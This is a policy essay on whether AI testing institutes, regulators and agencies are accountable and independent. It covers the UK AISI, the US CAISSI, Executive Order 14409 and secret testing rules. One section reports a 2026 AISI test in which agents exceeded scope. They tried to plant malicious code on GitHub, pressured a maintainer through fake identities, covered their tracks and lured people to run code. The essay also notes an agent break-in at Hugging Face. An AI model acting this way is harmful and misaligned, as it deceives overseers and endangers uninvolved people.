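# Whether AI regulators, auditors and international AI agencies become unaccountable powers

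## Who oversees AI developers, and to whom do the overseers answer?

AI oversight means testing, licensing and auditing the companies that build advanced AI models, and restraining them where the law allows. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the concern is about their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An overseer is any body that does some of this oversight, whether a government office, a private auditor or an organisation of states.

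The bodies that oversee AI developers are new. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. The United States followed with an institute in the Commerce Department, called CAISI from 2025 and CAISSI since autumn 2026. The European Union adopted its AI Act, a binding law, in 2024. Private and non-profit groups also test models by arrangement with the developers.

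Pressure for more oversight grew in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement, several times took serious actions that their operators had not intended. In one case OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). That September the heads of several developers signed voluntary commitments at the White House to internal model evaluations, independent external audits and oversight by company boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026).

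### Accountability

In political talk, "accountability" has come to mean almost anything good about government, and Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor (the person or organisation whose conduct is in question) and a forum, which may be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. This relation is accountability when the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

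Scholars dispute the last condition, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is only handing over information. He does not require that anyone impose them, and his examples include a fine, a veto, a call for a minister's resignation, and loss of reputation. He illustrates reputational loss with Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who went before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption, and whose career fell apart under the publicity.

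AISI was among the bodies that reported incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the House of Commons about those incidents and the government's response. Here the actor is the minister, who answers for AISI, and the forum is the House. Members can question him and criticise his answers, and the Prime Minister can dismiss him if he loses members' confidence. Any consequences reach AISI's own staff through the minister. Bovens allows for such indirect consequences. He notes that audit offices can usually expose mismanagement but not end it, and that parliament then puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency.

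If AISI had only published a report of the incident on its website, Bovens would call that transparency rather than accountability. A forum needs published information to judge, but publication alone does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which comes after a decision, from consultation, in which interested parties speak before it.

### Independence

An overseer is independent to the extent that it decides without direction from politicians or the firms it oversees. Formal independence is the protection it gets from legal rules on who appoints its head and for how long, where its money comes from, and which powers belong to it alone. De facto independence is how freely it decides in practice. Political scientists have built indices to score both, and an overseer can have more of one than the other.

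ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) in November 2026 that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request doesn't change the centre's formal place in the Commerce Department, but it could change what staff feel free to write. The officials spoke anonymously, and other people told the AP that being closer to the President might bring the centre more prominence and money, so any effect on its findings is so far an inference.

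An overseer needs some independence, because a government that can give it orders can have it bury an awkward finding or go after a developer that has fallen out of favour. The US Department of Defense, for example, classed Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after a quarrel over military use of its models, and Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) reports that some commentators took this for political retaliation. Firms can also steer an overseer, through money, jobs or control of information. Writers on regulation call it capture when a firm or state uses its influence over an overseer to turn it away from the public interest.

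Overseers clearly need to be accountable too. An overseer that answers to nobody can favour one developer over another, leak trade secrets, or ban a harmless model by mistake and never have to admit it.

An overseer's independence and its accountability conflict to some degree, but they apply at different times. Independence means that nobody can give the overseer orders while it is making a decision, and accountability means that it must defend the decision afterwards. A minister may not tell a judge how to rule, for example, but a higher court may overturn the ruling. The arrangement fails when the later consequence is harsh and the grounds for it are open-ended. If a minister can sack the head of an institute for an unwelcome test result, the head will know this before the test begins, and the threat will work much like an order. Whether an overseer can be both independent and accountable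 therefore depends a good deal on who can impose which consequences, and for what reasons.

The Just Security article, written by a founding member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, proposes similar boards for AI, independent of companies and governments and "answerable only to the public interest". The public interest is not a forum in Bovens's sense, because it cannot ask questions or impose consequences. The article does propose real checks: the boards would publish their decisions and how companies respond, and would work alongside watchdogs and academic laboratories. But the boards would also choose their own members and make decisions that bind companies, and the article names nobody who could overrule or dismiss the boards.

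### Five kinds of overseer

As of December 2026, the bodies that exist or have been proposed fall into five kinds. A testing institute evaluates models but has no legal power to approve or ban them. A regulator has legal powers to demand information, set conditions, impose fines or restrict a model. A third-party auditor is a private or non-profit body, separate from the developer, that checks the developer's claims or systems. An international network links national bodies that keep their own powers. An international agency would have its own staff and a mandate from states, but for AI it remains a proposal.

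| Kind and example | What it can do to a developer | Legal basis | Who appoints its head | Who can reverse its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute: UK AI Security Institute | Test models to which the developer gives access, and publish or pass on findings | No statute of its own; a unit of government under the Cabinet Office | The government | It takes no binding decisions; ministers can redirect its work |
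| Regulator: the European Commission's AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate a model, have it restricted or withdrawn; fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission itself; the EU's courts |
| Third-party auditor: METR, a US non-profit | Test or investigate by agreement, and publish what the agreement allows | Agreements with developers | Its own board | Nobody can annul a finding; the developer can refuse further access |
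| International network: International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nothing directly; its members run joint tests and compare methods | Joint statements by its members, no treaty | It has no head with authority over members; Britain coordinates | Each member decides for itself |
| International agency: none yet; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a common model | Whatever its treaty allowed, perhaps inspection | A future treaty | At the IAEA, the Board of Governors with the approval of all member states' General Conference | Depends on the treaty; most likely the member states |

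The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the Commission takes the formal decisions and answers for them in court. The Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. In the UK, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 while breaking up the department previously responsible for it, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

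NIST, the American institute's parent agency, describes the institute's duties on its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The institute is meant to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. One small office therefore has the job of both examining American developers and defending their interests abroad.

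### Too strong or too weak

Anyone who can restrain an AI developer also holds power. To restrain a developer that conceals a dangerous model, an overseer must be able to see what the developer would rather hide, and someone must be able to stop the release. Those abilities remain when the developer is honest and the overseer is wrong, or when the overseer has a grudge. If frontier models become as important to economies and armies as their makers expect, anyone who can delay one for a month will be able to do great favours and great damage. Appointing a second overseer to check the first raises the same problem, because someone must then oversee the second.

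Many people who follow AI policy have the opposite worry, that most overseers are too weak to threaten anyone, and there is a lot of evidence for it. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives federal agencies up to 30 days to examine a new model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners, but only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as short of licensing and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, ABC News reports, and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned in July.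 AISI has no more legal force than CAISSI. The Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest American models, and AISI's tests of frontier models resumed only around October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). When the British government announced further safeguards that month, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told ITPro that they created no new regulatory power and imposed no obligation on developers.

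Testing institutes, auditors and the network are weak, but the AI Office is not, at least on paper. The governments behind the institutes can also be powerful. The same Congressional Research Service paper that calls the American review voluntary mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. An executive can act forcefully even when its institute is weak, and it may cite the institute's technical findings when it does. Assessing the danger of abuse therefore requires looking at the executive's powers as well as the institute's.

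### Four questions

The answers to four questions show fairly precisely in what respect an overseer is unaccountable, which is more useful than simply calling it unaccountable. The questions are what the overseer can do, to whom it must explain itself, who can reverse its decisions, and who can replace or defund it.

Assessing what an overseer can do means looking beyond its legal powers. AISI cannot impose fines or bans, but if it reported that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, the report might frighten customers or prompt a minister to act. An overseer is answerable only if it has an actual duty to explain itself to a named forum, so speeches and blog posts are not enough.

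Reversing an overseer's decision and replacing the overseer solve different problems. If a European court strikes down a fine, the developer gets its money back, but the AI Office stays as it was. A parliament can punish an overseer by cutting its budget, but this does not help a developer whose model is off the market. Reversal also usually requires reasons, whereas a government can replace an overseer's head or cut its budget without giving any, so an overseer that fears only replacement has reason to please whoever can replace it.

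Governments can easily replace or reorganise the testing institutes. The US institute became CAISI in 2025 when the Commerce Secretary, under the President's direction, announced that he was reforming it, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. In the UK, Prime Minister Burnham moved AISI from one department to another. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026). The government could also cut AISI's funding, which it recently planned to increase by £120 million in the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026).

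Private bodies also depend on their funders. Meta's Oversight Board now recruits its own members, but Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. A Board member writes in Just Security that this has not compromised the Board's independence. That may well be true, but the evidence would be stronger if the Board had made Meta give up something it badly wanted to keep and Meta had continued the funding.

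## Who controls the government institutes that test AI models?

The British and American testing institutes depend on their governments, which fund them and choose their heads, and on developers, which supply the models. In 2026, politicians in both countries reorganised the institutes or changed who ran them, and the White House also hindered the British institute.

### A unit of the British government

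AISI has no statute of its own to fix its purpose, guarantee its budget or protect its director from dismissal, so a Prime Minister can change it by announcement. Andy Burnham did this as soon as he took office. On 21 July 2026 the Leader of the House of Lords issued a written statement on his behalf moving AISI to the Cabinet Office from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham was abolishing. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the changes would take effect the same day "where possible", so they did not wait for a vote in Parliament.

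AISI now belongs to a new unit in the Cabinet Office, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which is the part of the department closest to the Prime Minister. The unit also houses an AI Taskforce, which is meant to use AI to improve public services and raise economic growth, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce reports to the head of the civil service and to Narayan, the minister for AI, and its chair reports directly to the Prime Minister. The announcement gives no similar reporting lines for AISI.

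Narayan leads the Taskforce and answers for AISI in the House of Commons. One minister is therefore responsible both for persuading the public sector to adopt AI and for representing the institute that might find a model unsafe. These jobs will usually not conflict. But if AISI found a serious fault in a model that the government had just bought, Narayan would have a reason to want the finding delayed, and AISI's director would have no statute to cite if he wanted to refuse a delay.

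Being close to the Prime Minister also has advantages, because an institute with his public support is less likely to lose its budget quietly. In September Burnham argued at the United Nations General Assembly that AISI should play a leading role in AI regulation and safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

### Washington and the British testers

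AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, an MP complained in the Commons that such commitments were not enough, and the minister cited existing rules on how people use AI in reply, according to Westminster Brief. No British law required developers to give AISI their models, and in September one developer stopped doing so.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, though it had given access to similar American bodies. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

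Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official explained to Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

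It is unclear how widely the request applied. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which suggests the policy did not cover every frontier model, unless American officials had finished with Astra first. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, though Mint says the company appeared to comply. When Anthropic launched the model, it wrote that it was coordinating with the American government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story. That suggests officials had some say in who got access. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

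None of these accounts mentions a legal order. But Business Standard reports that earlier that year the same administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had good reason to take even a request seriously. A developer may lose its market if it defies the White House, a much greater loss than the British goodwill it would lose by disappointing AISI. AISI also had no decision to challenge in court, because the White House had addressed the companies, so the British government could only negotiate.

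The negotiations seem to have worked. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the Americans, but said that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...", as The Indian Express reported. The White House could make the same request next year, and AISI would be no better placed to resist it. More money would not help much, since AISI was already the best-funded government body of its kind.

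### The tests of July 2026

An institute this dependent can still do harm. In late July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and some of them began to target real people on the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

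In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files designed to get them to run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no evidence of harm, although it admits that several cases came close to causing it.

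AISI's own choices had made this possible. Its staff had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because they wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. Both were common practice among testers. But nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its intended scope. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on 28 July, when a general security system picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models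 improved.

AISI handled disclosure of the incident well. It told GitHub and other affected parties, helped GitHub remove what the agents had left behind, and published an account about a week after the discovery. But none of these steps involved anyone who could demand an explanation and impose a consequence. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, the American non-profit auditor, but AISI picked the reviewer and was still working out the scope with METR when it published its account. METR's findings could embarrass AISI, but METR had no power to discipline anyone there. The incident report mentions no regulator, court or parliamentary committee to which AISI had to explain itself.

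Narayan was the person best placed to demand an explanation, but in public he defended the institute. He told The Indian Express that two models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions", that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", and that finding such behaviour was exactly what AISI was for. His defence was partly right, since the behaviour was new and other testers needed to know about it. But in the quoted remarks he did not mention the open internet access, the faulty instructions or the three days that passed before anyone noticed. He may have been tougher in private. AISI turned down interview requests from Scientific American, and the government did not make its staff available.

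Two parliamentary committee chairs sent letters about AI in early September, but neither mentioned the July tests. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked for the government's view of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. She did not ask about AISI's own agents, which had targeted the public only weeks before. Three days later, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," wrote Byrne, who wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

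Byrne sent a copy to Narayan, who could then press de Zoete, which is the indirect route that Bovens describes. De Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1, also written in September, was addressed to Byrne. A committee can evidently get answers from AISI, at least if it keeps asking. But it has to know what to ask about, and it cannot itself replace the director or cut his budget.

### The American centre's directors

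The American centre had trouble with its own government in 2026, but it does not have to go through a foreign government to get access to the models. It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, although the companies take part voluntarily, as they do in the reviews under Executive Order 14409.

In April the Trump administration hired a director, Collin Burns, and dismissed him within days. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, reports at the time suggested that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, though this was never an official explanation. If the reports are right, nothing Burns did at the centre led to his dismissal. The administration presumably knew where he had worked when it hired him. If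 it objected to someone fresh from one developer testing its rivals, it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who leads the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, took over temporarily. In November the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, was still also serving as its acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This matters for independence because the centre has no separate director with a settled term who could at least object if the head of NIST wanted a finding changed.

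The centre also has a budget of only about $10 million a year and has lost staff. By August OpenAI, one of the companies that the centre tests, was lobbying policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The administration can sideline such a small office by leaving it out of programmes, without dismissing anyone or cutting anything. Part of the centre's work is finding security weaknesses in AI models. Yet in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security weaknesses across federal agencies, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre, as NDTV reported.

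In autumn 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name may not change the centre's work, but it suggests how closely the centre now follows the President's lead.

### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

In a report of 8 November, the Associated Press calls CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but this overstates its independence, since the administration could remove its director within a week. According to two former officials, staff were to report informally to a White House office, which the report does not identify. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI.

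Critics fear that the White House will politicise technical decisions, and that CAISSI will soften or bury its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The more hopeful view, that being nearer to the President would bring CAISSI attention and money, deserves some weight because obscurity has served the centre badly. The centre is not protecting anyone from dangerous models if it has a tiny budget and no permanent director, and the White House forgets to invite it.

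Burnham made a similar bet when he moved AISI next to his own office, but he announced the move in a published statement, and a named minister answers to the Commons for the result. An informal request may leave no document for Congress to ask about and no official who has to defend it. If a finding changed after a conversation with the White House, it would be hard to find out who changed it.

Both readings could be true, since CAISSI could gain money and become more timid at the same time. One sign of whether it has become timid would be whether it publishes anything that embarrasses the White House or a large American developer. The centre has stopped publishing its research for now. The earlier assessments that NDTV mentions covered two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and criticism of those models does not embarrass an American administration.

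The unnamed office could be the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to lead on AI, but the Associated Press does not connect the two. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the Force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a post in it. The report gives no formal reporting line for the Force. In practice it answers to the President, who created it, chose Clayton to lead it, and is also Clayton's superior in his intelligence post. The Force is therefore under the White House's influence and outside the Commerce Department, where CAISSI formally remains.

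The Force has already gone further than CAISSI can. On 9 October it announced that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times, which mentions no law behind the demand. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael makes model safety a national security matter, handled with executive discretion and secrecy, and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Congress can question Clayton, but intelligence chiefs give much of their testimony in closed sessions. If CAISSI's staff end up supplying the Force with test results, the people who decide what to do with them will be harder to question than the Commerce Department is.

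### Powers or instruments?

For now, both institutes are mostly controlled by others and have little power of their own. Neither could penalize anyone for Burns's dismissal or for the lost access to Mythos 5.1. British ministers control AISI's staff and money, but its access to models depends on American companies, and on the White House when it chooses to intervene. CAISI's position is simpler and probably worse, because the US administration controls its staff and can put heavy pressure on the companies that supply its models.

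In August AISI published a report that embarrassed itself and described bad behaviour by models from two developers on which it depends, which is evidence against too bleak a view of it. There is no sign that either developer punished it. Anthropic did withhold its next Mythos model four weeks later, but from every organisation outside the United States, so retaliation is an unlikely explanation. AISI also decides how to run its own tests, and in July it made bad choices that affected people with no connection to it. The chance of abuse at AISI is small as long as it cannot order anyone to do anything. An error that no outsider examines properly is more likely, and closer supervision of its tests would reduce that risk without giving ministers any say over the findings.

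Making AISI more independent of ministers would solve only part of the problem. A statute could give its director a fixed term, protect its budget, and perhaps even make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But the White House could still ask an American company to keep its newest model in the United States.

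## What is lost when governments test AI models in secret?

The White House influences what American testers publish as well as who leads them. In the summer of 2026 it set up a system in which officials examine a model before its developer releases it. It has shown the rules only to selected companies.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind this system on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a test for AI models and to design an arrangement under which developers could submit their models for testing.

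The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and electronic spying agency, decides whether a model qualifies. The Director must consult White House advisers and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order gives nobody outside government a right to see them.

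The arrangement is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The developer can also help officials choose the partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else.

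A separate clause states that the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Another states that the order gives no one a legal right they could enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days, or leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to sue under some other law.

The Mondaq analysis warns that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks harm to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide, which gave other developers a new reason to cooperate.

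### From public reports to private rules

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was examining unreleased models before the order. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, which cites NIST.

The public saw few of these. Fewer than ten public reports are known, and since 2025 they have mostly covered Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in 2026 the centre judged DeepSeek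 V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. In late 2024 the centre, then under an earlier name, published joint tests with AISI of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's early agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about testing. Most of the centre's work was therefore secret even before June 2026.

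In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Hindustan Times also ran the article, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also made CAISI remove its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

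Some officials thought the halt showed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing. If they were right, rivalry between offices explains at least part of the halt. Security alone is a weak explanation, because the administration could have stopped reports on sensitive American models and let the others continue.

The agencies finished the framework, as officials call the arrangement with developers, by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish the framework. An official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, staff went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly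 release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the rest of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

The public knows the framework's contents mainly through people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to the news site Axios. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model must be closed (the developer does not let others download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part.

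The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. There may be good reasons for this, since the most capable models are mostly closed and Washington cannot make a Chinese developer submit to review. But if an open model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot withdraw it as it could a closed model, because people will already have copied it. That is an argument for reviewing open models before release. The White House may have an answer, but it has not had to give one in public.

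### The Protect Democracy case

On 7 August Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies involved. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also sought the same information about the Gold Eagle programme on software flaws. The Act requires agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies.

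Protect Democracy sued on 1 September after receiving no records. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group says it is not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), it argues that the order makes only the benchmarking secret and leaves the framework unclassified.

The complaint calls the system "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and objects that the government has named no statute authorizing it. The lack of a named statute matters less than it seems, because a government needs little legal authority to ask companies for voluntary help. It would need much more if companies took part out of fear, and the terms of participation are one place to look for signs of such fear.

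By 15 September, Protect Democracy had already received 132 pages from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, nearly all of them redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed almost nothing beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November.

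In a letter of 30 October, the government said it could not release any part of the 30 records, which run to 60 pages. It had to supply a Vaughn index, a list describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The first record is the framework, seven pages dated 31 July. The second is a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority for both programmes. The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

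The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore choosing who got the most capable models before they had settled the rules. They may have been working from a sensible draft, but the public cannot compare their choices with the draft or the final version.

The government's legal case for withholding the framework is weaker than its case for withholding the partner lists or the draft order. It argues that the partner lists come from the developers' confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to protect them. The draft order contains discussion with government lawyers, and the law usually protects such advice. For the framework, the government invokes the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records, but in August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified.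 Someone may have classified it since, or part of it may have been classified all along. The government also invokes the privilege for internal deliberation, which mainly protects advice and drafts that precede a decision, but officials had already gone through the framework with companies.

The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, restated that an agency usually has to give "specific, non-conclusory justifications" for withholding records. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds as of 6 November.

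Other people have to make decisions without seeing the rules. Protect Democracy's memorandum mentions California legislators, who were about to vote on their own AI standards. Congress had to decide whether to extend the legal protections on which Gold Eagle appears to depend. Independent evaluators could not know whether the government's review would catch the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page report on that incident within about six weeks, and outside investigators published their own account the same day. The public therefore knows far more about how OpenAI's safeguards failed than about how the government checks OpenAI's models.

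### Five layers of information

A model test produces several kinds of information, some much more dangerous to publish than others. The table separates this information into five layers and gives a reasonable time to publish each.

| Layer | What it contains | Best reason to withhold it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The threshold for a covered model; the rules for choosing trusted partners | Developers may keep a model just below the line | At once |
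| Method | Number of attempts, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on | Some details may give away the tasks | At once, without those details |
| Models tested | Names, and dates of submission and clearance | Unreleased products are trade secrets | When the developer releases the model |
| Results | Scores, weaknesses found and the official decision | Attackers could use a weakness that nobody has fixed | After release and a fixed period for repairs |
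| Test items | The tasks themselves | Developers could train on them, and some could teach an attacker | When testers stop using them, if they are harmless |

The most serious argument for secrecy is that disclosure could be dangerous. Merve Hickok, who heads a research group on AI policy and is a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. This justifies withholding the test items and any result that points to an unrepaired flaw, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the threshold for covering a model. Suppose officials announced that a model is covered if it can break into a simulated company network without help in half of its attempts. A foreign intelligence service might learn a little about American priorities,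 but a criminal would learn nothing useful.

Secrecy also keeps developers from training a model on the test questions, which would make its score partly a measure of memory. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but testers can do so and still report scores. In one CAISI evaluation, NIST published results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, using questions that are not public. A developer who knew the threshold for review might keep a model just below it, but review is voluntary, so a developer who wants to avoid it can decline. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers, so the companies with the most reason to game the threshold may learn roughly where it lies while the public does not.

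The trade-secret argument for secrecy mostly depends on timing. A developer can reasonably object if the government reveals an unreleased model to competitors. Once the model is on sale, neither its name nor the fact that officials tested it is a trade secret. Customer lists stay sensitive for longer, but the government could publish how many partners it cleared, from which industries and under what rule, without naming them.

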